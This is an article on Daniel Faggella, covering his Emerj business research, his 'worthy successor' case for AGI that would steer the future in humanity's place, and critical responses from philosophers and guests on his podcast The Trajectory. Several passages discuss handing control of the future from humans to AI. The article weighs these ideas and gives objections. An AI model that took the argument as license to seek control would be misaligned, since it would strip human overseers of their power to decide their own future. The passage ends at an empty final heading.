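# Daniel Faggella: from AI business research to the "worthy successor" view

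## Faggella's career at Emerj and his move to writing about AGI

Daniel Faggella is an American entrepreneur and podcaster who founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm that studies how companies profit from AI. He is now better known for arguing that the goal of advanced AI development should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future.

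Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A posthuman intelligence is a nonhuman mind, either artificial or descended from humans, that far exceeds human abilities. Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond their present limits, for instance by linking brains to computers, so they can welcome posthuman minds and expect to be among them. AI successionists think that AI may or should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

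Two other camps disagree about how fast AI should be developed. People in AI safety try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe through research and advocacy. Accelerationists, whose movement is often called e/acc, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Faggella doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, a podcast interview from about 2024, he told the technology journalist Koetsier that he hopes intelligence will rise far beyond the human level, but doubts that a reckless race would produce a worthy successor.

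### From self-defense videos to AI research

Faggella comes from Wakefield, Rhode Island, and earned a bachelor's degree in kinesiology and psychology at the University of Rhode Island in 2010. As a student he opened a martial arts gym at the back of his father's carpet store. He later sold it for just over $100,000, according to *URI student project turns into multi-million dollar business* in the university's student newspaper, The Good Five Cent Cigar. He also competed in Brazilian jiu-jitsu and won a national title in 2011.

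He then took a master's degree in positive psychology, the study of what makes people flourish, at the University of Pennsylvania. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, has the fullest account of his career. Its page, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, dates the degree to 2011 and says his thesis was on skill acquisition. Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, the biography on his own company's site, instead lists a degree in cognitive science and dates it to the end of 2012. Positive psychology is better supported, because Robohub's *Daniel Faggella*, an author page from his early years in business, names the same Pennsylvania program. The Emerj biography probably confuses the degree with a later event, since Faggella says he became convinced at the end of 2012 that AI mattered above all else.

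By the time he finished at Pennsylvania, he had started Science of Skill, which sold self-defense courses online and took in $2 million in 2016. He sold it in February 2017 for a little over $1 million to fund his AI company, then called TechEmergence. The Lifeboat Foundation reports that sale but also lists him as chief executive of Science of Skill until January 2019. He may have stayed on under the new owners, but the later date is more likely a mistake. The sale is well documented. IEET's *Tech Emergence Founder Dan Fagella Announces The Sale Of Science Of Skill* (2017), a March 20 press release reposted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes the buyers as an independent group from the Cleveland area. CIC's *Dan Faggella*, a June 2017 note from the shared office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he had started the business, confirms that he grew and sold it.

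The Lifeboat Foundation dates the founding of TechEmergence to 2012 and the start of its podcast to 2013. The money from the sale therefore paid for the firm's growth, not its founding. The foundation lists Faggella as chief executive only from 2018, which suggests that TechEmergence was a sideline until he had sold the other company. TechEmergence became Emerj sometime between the press release of March 2017 and January 23, 2019, when *27. Governments and Post-humans with Dan Faggella* (Byford and Faggella, 2019), an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast, introduced the firm as Emerj, formerly TechEmergence.

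According to his Lifeboat Foundation profile, Faggella was chief executive and head of research at Emerj until 2025 and is now founder emeritus and strategic adviser. The MediaGrowth Executive Summit, a trade conference in Chicago, still billed him as founder and head of research in April 2026. But conference organizers often print whatever biography they have on file, and an adviser who still guides the leadership team has a similar role to a head of research. The best date for the change is therefore still 2025, although it rests on that one profile.

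### What Emerj sells

Emerj is a publisher and market research firm for business readers. Its staff interview startup founders, academics and executives who run AI programs at Fortune 500 companies, and turn the interviews into podcasts, articles, white papers and guides. Paying members get a library of interviews and analyses of specific uses of AI. The Lifeboat Foundation reports that the firm reaches more than 1.5 million readers and listeners a year and that its main podcast has passed six million downloads.

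Much of the business, however, is selling access to that audience. According to The Good Five Cent Cigar, TechEmergence in its early form helped AI startups get noticed by executives at buying companies and collected market research for free in the process. The later business is similar but larger. Vendors pay for educational content, sales leads and introductions to executives. The MediaGrowth Executive Summit named Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, Deloitte, Hitachi and IBM among the firms that use Emerj this way.

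Emerj's interviews provide first-hand accounts of what large companies do with AI, which few outsiders can get. But the people interviewed are describing their own projects and seldom have reason to dwell on failures. Emerj also helps vendors reach buyers, so it may not be quite the "unbiased voice" described in Faggella's biographies. The research still has value, but it is closer to trade journalism than to a controlled study of AI's financial returns.

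Faggella's work at Emerj had little to do with posthuman minds. He told Koetsier that the company took up 80 hours of his week, and that when he spoke with the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, he spent the hour on AI in banking. He had found that most executives did not want to hear about what might come after humanity and preferred to think that their children would be enjoying the family lake house in 25 years.

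### The polls of AI researchers

The firm also ran at least three polls on subjects that banks were unlikely to pay for. In 2015 Faggella and his staff asked 33 AI researchers when they believed, with 90 percent confidence, that AI would be capable of self-aware consciousness. Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?* describes the panel as a mix of the firm's more experienced interview guests and well-known AGI researchers. Eight of the 33 chose the years 2036 to 2060. Since November 2018, only Emerj members have had access to the full results. Because the question asked for 90 percent confidence, a careful respondent would name a later year than the one he or she thought most likely.

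The next poll was about risk. Faggella (2016), in *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks*, reported that 36 percent of the 33 respondents (twelve people) named automation and its economic effects as the likeliest AI-related risk of the next 20 years, while 18 percent (six) saw no real risk. Over the next 100 years, human mismanagement of AI came first with 27 percent (nine), and automation second with 21 percent (seven). The staff sorted the free-form answers into categories afterwards, and admitted in Emerj's *Risks of AI* that other categories were possible. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, took part. Faggella later recalled that Bengio then thought AI risk was not worth considering even over a century. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn of it.

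A later and longer poll dealt with the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and profoundly changes society. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* covers 32 researchers with doctorates, almost all of them in AI. Of those who answered, 62 percent expected the singularity before 2100, 17 percent expected it later, and 21 percent thought it would probably never happen. These percentages match 29 answers (18, 5 and 6) rather than 32, so three people seem to have skipped the question. The firm also asked what part humans would play afterwards. Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* reports that 63 percent thought humans would still have a role, 33 percent thought it could go either way, and one respondent was sure humans would be irrelevant.

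Emerj's writers compared their panel's singularity dates with an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but they misread the survey. Its median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Emerj's writers took the 2075 estimate to mean that half the respondents saw a 90 percent chance of human-level AI arriving only after that year, which made their own panel look far bolder.

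Thirty-odd volunteers are too few to predict when the singularity will come, and the firm conceded that people who believe in it may have been more likely to reply. The polls are better evidence of Faggella's own interests. From 2015 on, while selling market research to executives, he was asking scientists when machines would become conscious and, some years later, whether people would still matter once machines had surpassed them.

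### Whether he changed his mind

Faggella's later work on posthuman minds seems to continue an earlier interest rather than mark a change of direction. The best evidence is *Conscious AI*, an Emerj essay he first published in February 2016. It argues that if consciousness is what ultimately matters morally, and if people may be able to create it in machines and expand it without obvious limit, then creating it may be the most important moral act conceivable. He asked readers to consider how to design what might "come after us" and supersede us.

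He also explained that he wrote so little about it because research for executives "is a business, whereas dealing in ethics is not." He planned to grow a profitable firm faster than any nonprofit could grow, and to be the first adviser governments and companies turned to when they needed help with the larger questions. The text dates from 2016, but Faggella revised it in March 2017, and someone must have edited it again later, because it uses the name Emerj when the firm was still called TechEmergence. But he said much the same to the student reporter at The Good Five Cent Cigar after selling Science of Skill. He told the paper that global regulation of AI was "the most ethically relevant thing I can do as a human right now".

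Other records from those years also show Faggella's interest in transhumanism and consciousness. His early book was *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism*. His author's note on the May 2016 risk poll mentions the "pressing issues and opportunities with augmenting consciousness" and a separate website, SentientPotential.com, for his interviews with philosophers. By April 2017 he was on the advisory board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He gave his first TEDx talk in 2014, and his TEDx talks include "Tinkering with consciousness" and "What will we do when the robots can feel?" The Machine Ethics interview of January 2019 covered "our post-human trajectory" along with advice to companies.

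Emerj published Faggella's essays on AGI. He wrote *The International Governance of AI* after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In it, he said that he had been making the essay's appeal since 2013 and that its theme had compelled him to found Emerj. He assumed that every species either dies out or evolves into something else, and that the most intelligent beings of the distant future will not be human. In a companion essay, *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, named after the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, he reduced humanity's long-term concerns to two: what a beneficial transition beyond humanity would be, and how to reach it without self-destruction.

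One thing that did change was his sense of how much time remained. In 2016 he thought time might be on humanity's side, and in the governance essay he expected "super-powerful" AI to become viable around 2040 to 2060. On a podcast from the technology publisher TechTarget, while he was still running Emerj, he argued that AGI would arrive sooner than many people think and that humanity would probably "fade out" not long afterwards. "Sooner than many people think" is the publisher's paraphrase and includes no year, so it is better evidence of a change in tone than of a new forecast.

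His view of who would succeed humanity also narrowed. The older essays give humans with enhanced brains as much prominence as machines, and list, among other hopes, that people might keep their own minds going for a long time in blissful virtual worlds. He had not dropped that hope when he spoke to Koetsier, but on the TechTarget podcast the best he offered humanity was "a nice way of bowing out".

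The larger change is that Faggella became more confident about values and moved from calling for a debate over them to arguing a side. In the governance essay, he urged nations to admit that morality has no universal right answer and to negotiate over which futures to seek. A few years later, he told Koetsier that the rise of intelligence beyond humanity would be "the great moral good". His sympathies were already plain in the governance essay, which lists the spread of conscious good across the galaxy among the opportunities.

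Nearly all of this is Faggella's own account, and the neatest parts are retrospective, so he may have tidied them up. According to his Lifeboat Foundation profile, the future of life beyond humanity has been his purpose since he was 24, which would be about 2012 if he left college at the usual age. That date matches his other statements, but he is the source of them all. In his favor, he wrote publicly about this interest in 2016, when it could not have helped his sales and might have put off the executives he was courting.

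His audience also partly explains the timing of the move. In the months after ChatGPT's release, he was still appearing on business shows to discuss how generative AI fits into office work. One example is the Earley AI Podcast episode *Human Cognitive Science*, whose show notes linked to one of his essays on posthuman futures. He told Koetsier that he generally had to wait for people to take AGI seriously before they would discuss what should follow it, and by then Bengio and others had begun to take it seriously. His 2016 plan was for Emerj to lead that conversation, but he instead founded a separate podcast and newsletter, The Trajectory, in April 2024, and gave up running Emerj the following year.

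## The essay "A Worthy Successor" and its argument

Before Faggella launched The Trajectory in April 2024, he published the essay behind it, "A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI". The essay was out by March 2024, when he discussed it on the London Futurists podcast. The hosts, Wood and Chace, had heard him speak at a conference on beneficial general intelligence in Panama City, and they listed the essay among the episode's follow-ups. The episode gives the earliest firm date for his public use of the phrase "worthy successor". He then spent about 15 minutes on the idea in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), a podcast interview released on May 3 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology.

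Faggella's definition of a worthy successor includes both a description, that the mind is supremely capable and morally valuable, and a judgment, that people should gladly let it take charge. He states the judgment more strongly in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, an episode of The Trajectory, where he speaks of intelligences that "deserve to steer the future".

TechTarget quotes another version from Faggella's writing, in which the successor has more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity and "(subsequently)" more moral value. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability, so any sufficiently powerful mind would be worthy. In his fuller account, however, Faggella requires two traits that power alone does not guarantee.

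### Consciousness and autopoiesis

Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences. Without consciousness, it could fill the galaxy with activity and nobody would be there to enjoy or suffer any of it.

The other trait is autopoiesis, which literally means "self-creation". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word in the 1970s for the way a living cell, such as a bacterium, continually produces its own parts. Faggella means something much more demanding, a mind's power to keep evolving and to open up new kinds of experience and value.

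Faggella expressed the gist of both traits some years before the essay, writing in *The International Governance of AI* that humans are morally valuable because of their "rich consciousness" and their ability to understand and create. The two traits have since become a fixed part of his argument. In *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a January 2026 interview, he and the journalist Robert Wright discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient and then turned to the two traits of a worthy successor.

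Faggella calls his wider outlook axiological cosmism. Axiology is the study of value, and he holds that intelligence exists to widen what is possible and valuable, not only to serve human needs. He cites Spinoza and Nietzsche in support. Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, held that each thing strives to persevere in its being. He called this striving *conatus* and a thing's power to act *potentia*. In *Conatus as Viability*, Yamaki and Churiki (2026) restate conatus mathematically as the condition that E[dP/dt], the expected rate of change in a system's viability P, never falls below zero.

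On that reading, a thing can satisfy Spinoza's principle just by preserving itself, without creating anything new, so Faggella also needs Nietzsche. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche described man as a bridge and not a goal, and looked forward to a higher kind of being who would create new values. Combining the two ideas gives roughly Faggella's picture, in which life strives both to continue and to surpass its current form.

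### The argument in steps

Faggella's case for aiming at a worthy successor runs as follows:

1. Humanity will not last in its present form.
2. Beings other than humans can have value and create it, and most of what could be valuable is still undiscovered.
3. A conscious mind that kept developing itself could reach far more of this value than people can.
4. Therefore, the purpose of AGI should be to bring about such a mind.

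Few people would dispute that humanity will eventually change or die out. Even the journalist Sigal Samuel, who attacks successionism in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), grants that humans will not look the same in a thousand or a million years. But this is no reason to hurry, and it leaves open whether our successors should be machines or our own descendants.

Faggella illustrates the point with a flame and a torch. The flame is life and consciousness, and the torch is whichever species carries it. A torch burns out, but its flame can pass to another. He uses the image to encourage people to care more about the flame than about the species now carrying it. On the TechTarget podcast, he said that keeping the torch of life alive would mean a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps "escape into other dimensions".

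Faggella uses the horseshoe crab to support the claim that most value is undiscovered. The animal has kept much the same shape for hundreds of millions of years. If evolution had stopped there, or if the crabs had been able to insist that all later life serve their purposes, there would have been no music, mathematics or friendship, and no crab could have known what was missing. Humans may now be in the same position, unable to know what would be lost if development stopped with them or had to serve human purposes.

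This is a good reason for humility about the limits of human experience. It is weaker evidence that the undiscovered part is mostly good, because minds very different from ours might also discover new kinds of misery. The comparison is also awkward because horseshoe crabs still exist, are not our ancestors, and did not have to disappear for humans to evolve. Their treatment by a more intelligent species is not encouraging either, since drug companies bleed them to test vaccines for contamination.

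The argument also depends on the premise that people ought to bring about more value when they can, which Faggella tends not to emphasize. Many would deny it. A couple may believe that another child would have a wonderful life and still feel no duty to have one. If creating value is admirable but optional, a worthy successor would be good to build, but it would not follow that building one is the purpose of AGI.

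### Four imagined AIs

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Faggella. It applies his two traits to four invented machines.

| Imagined AI | Conscious? | Keeps developing itself? | Has both traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accounting program that does the same job forever | No | No | No |
| A mind that listens to one symphony forever, in bliss | Yes | No | No |
| A fleet of probes that redesigns itself and settles the galaxy but feels nothing | No | Yes | No |
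| A mind that has experiences and keeps inventing new senses, arts and sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounting program is an easy case. The symphony listener is harder, since its happiness is real and hurting it would be wrong. It still fails as a worthy successor because it will never find a new kind of value. A universe full of such listeners would be pleasant, but in Faggella's terms the flame would have stopped spreading.

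The probes are the most important case because they could easily pass for a success. They are intelligent and very hard to kill, and if moral value simply followed from capability, they would meet the definition that TechTarget quotes. Faggella's consciousness requirement rules them out. But not every philosopher would agree that nothing matters to the probes. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, asks what gives a being a good of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. The default answer is sentience, but Bruckner also considers a rival view that appeals to teleology, or being organized toward ends. If a being can have interests without feeling anything, the probes might have some. Faggella could still insist that a good nobody experiences is a poor replacement for human life.

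Only the inventive, conscious mind has both traits, but it can have both without being kind. It might use part of its endless creativity to find new ways of tormenting people.

### Whether humanity should hand over control

That possibility is one reason to separate the goal of building such a mind from that of letting it rule. Someone could accept the whole numbered argument and still refuse to hand over control. Justifying the handover requires at least that the new mind would use its power well and that the people then alive have no stronger claim to decide their own future. Faggella's definition includes the handover in its phrase about gladly preferring the successor's rule, but the two traits do not establish that this step is justified.

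Some of the best arguments for the step come from an essay by the research nonprofit Forethought on handing over to AIs that pursue the good. The essay answers the worry that the result would be alien to human values. It points out that the future is likely to fall far short of the best possible anyway, so the handover only has to be better than the alternative. Human values will also change greatly over long periods whether or not AI takes charge. And on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want if they reflected ideally, in which case the result would not be so alien.

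The essay also suggests a bargain. Current values could govern the region of space around us, while AIs devoted to producing as much value as possible could take the distant regions. This would give Faggella most of what he wants, since nearly all of the universe is distant. It would also show that a successor can explore new kinds of value without governing the people who built it. But the bargain would be hard to enforce, because once the AIs were far more powerful than humans, humans would be relying on them to keep it.

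### Purpose in the universe

Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom she quotes, object that successionists read a purpose into the universe and then infer what people ought to do from what is the case. Evolution has produced increasingly intelligent beings, but this does not show that the trend has a purpose or that people have a duty to continue it. Cancer cells also multiply and adapt, but doctors do not treat that as a reason to help them.

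The objection works best against Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who describes his movement as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward intelligence. Faggella is more careful. In the governance essay, he wrote only that if the cosmos has a meaning or purpose, AGI is far more likely than humans to discover it. He also denied that morality has a universal right answer. He can therefore value the spread of conscious, creative life, and invite others to value it too, without relying on a cosmic purpose.

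If axiological cosmism is one man's preference, as that reply implies, people who do not share it have no duty to give way to a successor. The claim that intelligence *exists* to widen what is valuable then also needs rewording, because it sounds like a claim about purpose. Spinoza does not support such a claim, since he dismissed purposes in nature as human inventions (*Ethics*, Part I, appendix).

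### Loyalty to humans

Samuel also asks to whom a successor would be "more valuable". In her view, value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us." Faggella can easily answer part of this, because a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life could matter to it as much as ours does to us. But Samuel can agree and still ask why people should put its interests ahead of their own.

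The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He argued that "She's a human being" is a reason people recognize for caring especially about someone, and that it needs no further support from intelligence or any other trait. People who give this reason are not claiming that humans matter more to the universe, and Williams thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anyone matters more or less. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who arrive to manage the planet and conclude, perhaps correctly, that things would go better if they changed or removed us. If some humans sided with the aliens on impartial grounds, Williams thought the right question to ask them was whose side they were on.

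Williams would give the same answer to Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Faggella has a reply of sorts, having told an audience in New York that it would be a mistake to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Loyalty to humans does become vague when humans themselves are changing, and someone who would welcome a great-grandchild with an enhanced brain already accepts some departure from the species. But Williams needed to show only that the people now alive may favor one another and the descendants they care about, not that this loyalty must last forever.

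Nina Panickssery argues that it matters whether humanity's successors are its descendants. *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, addresses successionism in general and compares two ways chimpanzees could be replaced by something smarter. They could evolve into humans. Or they could raise llamas for meat, and the llamas could become brilliant and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Even if the llamas ran the world better, the chimps would have good reason to prefer their own descendants. For the same reason, Panickssery would accept slower expansion into space and less total value. The llama scenario challenges Faggella's horseshoe crab example, which makes being replaced by one's creation look like ordinary evolution.

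Panickssery thinks trying to build a worthy AI successor is worthwhile only if human extinction is nearly inevitable. Faggella told TechTarget that humanity would most likely fade out soon after AGI. Because AGI itself would cause that extinction, the prediction can justify building a successor only if somebody else is going to build AGI regardless. Faggella thinks this is the default, so the disagreement is partly about whether governments and companies can still stop building AGI.

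*Alignment and Succession*, another LessWrong post about the general view, opposes maximizing a formal measure of value, such as entropy or complexity. A reader who agreed pointed out that such a measure could favor a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers. But the reader also replied that successionism need not maximize anything, since replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would be succession too, however unappealing.

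Faggella avoids the worst of this because he offers no formula, and his consciousness requirement rules out the gas cloud. But he still needs to explain how to tell a valuable new kind of experience from one that is merely new, and autopoiesis does not explain this. The reader would be delighted for a new and better kind of forest to exist somewhere but would not want it to replace all the forests on Earth, because variety is also valuable. Similarly, a successor that lived alongside humanity would preserve more variety than one that replaced it, which might limit the damage.

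### Knowing whether a machine is conscious

The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to tell the inventive, conscious mind from the unfeeling probes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. There is still no test for sentience in AI. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from text written by people who had them.

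Looking for humanlike signs is also risky. Ye (2025) argues in *Anthropocentrism* that researchers cannot escape a human viewpoint when they study other minds, but that they misuse it when they treat specifically human traits as requirements for consciousness, which excludes any mind that works differently. Ye considers it better to take human experience as a provisional reference point and stay ready to revise it. Even this method gives researchers only a starting point, and it will be least reliable for a mind as unlike ours as the one Faggella hopes for.

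The two possible mistakes are also not equally bad. If people wrongly conclude that a machine feels nothing, they may mistreat it, perhaps on a terrible scale, but they can correct the error later. If they wrongly conclude that it is conscious and let it replace them, consciousness ends and nobody is left to notice the error. The best reply on Faggella's behalf is that this is a reason to avoid haste, not to reject the goal. People could keep control until they understood consciousness far better. That might take centuries, but the delay would be acceptable because his argument concerns the distant future of life.

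### A slower race under international control

Faggella wants to wait, though probably not for centuries. He calls the present race to AGI reckless and favors slower progress under international governance. *The International Governance of AI* gives his reasons. He assumes that people and nations act in their own interest, so an arms race is the default. He expects each competitor to seek "unassailable relative power" while trying to look benevolent, and he thinks a war fought with superhuman AI could kill everyone. In his view, humanity may be able to slow and guide the evolution of intelligence but not stop it.

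He proposed a global body with two jobs. The first, which he called steering, would be to maintain a map of possible futures, good and bad, with support from the public and national leaders. The second, transparency, would be to set rules for building and using the technology and to detect anyone stockpiling it or developing it carelessly. Nations would plan backward, agreeing first on the outcomes they preferred over the next 100 to 200 years, then over the next 20 to 60, and finally on the policies needed now.

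None of this would happen unless voters cared. Faggella uses the term "political singularity" for the moment when the public realizes that one political question matters more than any other: whether, and under what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers.

Faggella wrote that agreement on preferable futures, and on how to regulate them, is "probably impossible". He also conceded that an ungoverned race might produce a far more capable AI, better able to survive and to populate the galaxy. If only capability mattered, this would be an argument for racing. His requirement that a successor be conscious gives him a reason to resist that argument, because the strongest AI would win an arms race, and companies and armies have little reason to check whether it feels anything.

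OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Faggella, by contrast, wants to slow down so that humanity can eventually hand control to something that deserves it.

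## The Trajectory podcast and the answers of safety researchers and accelerationists

Faggella has put these ideas to more than 60 scientists, philosophers and policy experts on his podcast, The Trajectory. The first episode listed is a five-minute welcome from March 7, 2024, a few weeks before the April start date given in some accounts and at about the same time as the essay. Faggella had been preparing the podcast for months. He interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in October 2023 and released the conversation in June 2024.

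Faggella announced the podcast on Emerj's website in *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, where he promised to cover the "realpolitik" of AGI, or the struggle for power over it. The podcast has three standing questions: who the power players in AGI are and what drives them, what posthuman future humanity is moving toward or should move toward, and what people should do about it. The second question assumes a posthuman future, so a guest who wants to prevent one has to begin by rejecting the question.

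By October 6, 2026, Faggella, in *The Trajectory*, had released 69 episodes: the welcome and 68 interviews in seven series.

| Series | Interviews | Began | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Destinations | 5 | March 2024 | Which futures to seek or avoid |
| Worthy Successor | 34 | July 2024 | Which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future |
| AGI Governance | 12 | November 2024 | What rules AGI needs and who could enforce them |
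| AI Safety Connect | 2 | March 2025 | International cooperation and the ethics of posthuman minds |
| US-China AGI Relations | 5 | May 2025 | Rivalry and cooperation between the two countries |
| Early Experience of AGI | 3 | June 2025 | What people may live through as AGI arrives |
| Stewarding the Flame | 7 | Mid-2026 | What living things have that nonliving things lack |

Half of the interviews are in the Worthy Successor series, which Faggella first planned to be short. He billed the sixth episode, in October 2024, as the last, but brought the series back five months later.

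The audience is modest. CastFox, a podcast analytics service, estimated from chart positions in mid-2026 that a new episode reached between 3,800 and 17,000 people in its first month. The guest list is more impressive, but Faggella chooses whom to invite, so the balance of opinion on the show is weak evidence of the balance in the field. A guest who agrees to an interview in the series called Worthy Successor also does not necessarily endorse the idea. The episode titles and notes are the show's own summaries and contain occasional mistakes. For example, one note describes the physicist Max Tegmark as the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

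### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella devised a three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix (ITPM), to compare people's views. He presented it in Panama City in early 2024 and explained it in the London Futurists podcast episode *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024). One axis is the future a person wants. Faggella told Koetsier that its positions are preservation, progression and ascension, which roughly mean keeping humanity as it is, improving human life while people stay in charge, and bringing about posthuman minds. The other axis is how the person would pursue that future, whether through control, collaboration or openness.

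The examples in this table are illustrations, not Faggella's own.

| | Control | Collaboration | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preservation** | One power forbids everyone to build AGI | Nations sign a treaty against AGI | Anyone may build AGI, but people choose not to |
| **Progression** | One power licenses AI tools | Nations agree on which AI tools are safe | Anyone may build AI tools |
| **Ascension** | One power builds a posthuman mind | Nations agree when and how to build one | Anyone may race to build one |

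Faggella used the grid as a common framework for the five AGI Destinations interviews and linked to it in the notes for each. His own writings put him in the cell for ascension through collaboration. Accelerationists who welcome posthuman minds belong in the adjacent cell, under openness. The grid therefore shows that people can want the same distant future and disagree completely about policy, which a simple division into accelerationists and "doomers" obscures.

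The grid has no axis for time, however, and many of the guests' disagreements are about when to build AGI. Someone who wants a posthuman mind in ten years and someone who wants one in a thousand would share a cell, though the second would probably support a pause now.

### Guests who want to wait or keep AI as a tool

Bengio was the first guest on The Trajectory, in an episode titled "Why We Shouldn't Blast Off to AGI Just Yet". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety work, followed with "The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI". Tallinn had signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. "Just yet" and "before" both leave open what should happen after the wait. Faggella also wants a slower race, so he can accept nearly everything the two now ask for. He would disagree with them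 later if they wanted to use the extra time to ensure that AI stayed under human control permanently.

Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Faggella about the goal. George's episode is called "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". A tool has no purposes of its own, so there is no question of whether it deserves to rule. Faggella's horseshoe crab example is an argument against this position, but George could accept losing whatever value lies beyond human purposes. The two may want different things from AI even if they agree on all the facts about it.

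The AGI Governance series has featured more committed opponents of an AI race. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, was the guest on *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race* (2025). Andrea Miotti, who founded the advocacy group ControlAI, had appeared two weeks earlier in the episode "A Human-First AI Future". He had recently co-written *A Narrow Path*, a plan that would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. Faggella asks everyone in the series to rate the importance of AGI governance from 1 to 10, then asks what it should attempt, what form it might take, and what innovators and regulators should do now. Guests can answer these questions without accepting any posthuman goal.

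Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma to explain why it is hard to stop. Each competitor does better by racing, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. According to the notes, Russell wants governments to set enforceable red lines and thinks international talks might start with principles that everyone already accepts. He wants to escape the dilemma to keep AI controllable, whereas Faggella also wants to give humanity time to choose a good successor.

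Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, is harder to classify. The Trajectory titled his January 2025 episode "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway". Yudkowsky has long argued for halting advanced AI and making people smarter, partly because smarter people would be more likely to solve the technical problem of AI safety. Enhanced humans would also start with human motives, while nobody yet knows how to give an AI motives reliably. Enough enhancement would also lead to posthuman minds. Faggella's older essays gave this route as much prominence as AI, so he and Yudkowsky may be closer in their long-term goals than their reputations suggest.

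### Guests who would accept a successor on conditions

Bostrom opened the Worthy Successor series in July 2024 with "AGI That Saves Room for Us". The title matches an argument he had made with the philosopher Carl Shulman in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". They compared three ways of dividing future resources between humans and digital minds that could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans could. Giving everything to the digital minds might produce the most well-being. But giving them 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent would produce nearly as much, and humans would still be very rich because the economy would be so large.

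This makes full replacement look hard to justify, since the digital minds would gain almost nothing from the last hundredth of a percent and humans would lose everything. Bostrom's condition doesn't conflict with Faggella's definition, which is about who steers the future, not who survives in it. Still, people would get much more under this condition than the "nice way of bowing out" that Faggella has spoken of. Like Forethought's bargain over the distant regions of space, it would be hard to enforce.

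Other guests in the series put their conditions on the successor's values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's episode is about an AGI that "evolves our values without replacing them". His condition is continuity, so a mind whose values did not develop from ours would fail it, however wonderful those values were. Anders Sandberg, who studies humanity's long-term future, spoke about "blooming" the space of intelligence and value, which is close to what Faggella means by autopoiesis. The former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo discussed a range of positive posthuman futures. Judging by the title of his August 2025 episode, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", the British cosmologist Martin Rees treats consciousness as the decisive condition. That is even more permissive than Faggella's position, which also requires autopoiesis.

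In his November 2025 interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputed that the successor should be a single mind, and described it instead as a civilization made wiser with AI's help. This would make the idea much less troubling, since people already expect later civilizations to replace their own. It would also spread power among many parties, so one badly made machine could not determine the whole outcome.

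David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, offered the most developed alternative in August 2026. He had just left the British research agency ARIA, where he led work on AI that engineers could mathematically verify to be safe. He told Faggella that a worthy successor needs wisdom more than intelligence, sentience or the ability to survive. He defines wisdom as grasping facts about what ought to be, just as knowledge is grasping facts about what is. He thinks spreading intelligence and power across the cosmos is good only to the extent that it also spreads wisdom.

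Davidad's condition addresses a weakness in Faggella's two traits, which is that a conscious and endlessly inventive torturer could have both. A wise mind would know that torture is wrong, although it would also have to care about that. But wisdom in this sense requires moral facts, and Faggella denied in his governance essay that morality has a universal right answer. If he kept that position, he would have to say whose idea of wisdom the successor should have. Faggella also asked whether humanity should be a "steward of the flame" or a "ward of the cosmos". Davidad refused to assign everyone the same role, since some people might want to help shape posthuman life while others would prefer to be left in peace.

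### Guests who welcome succession or oppose regulation

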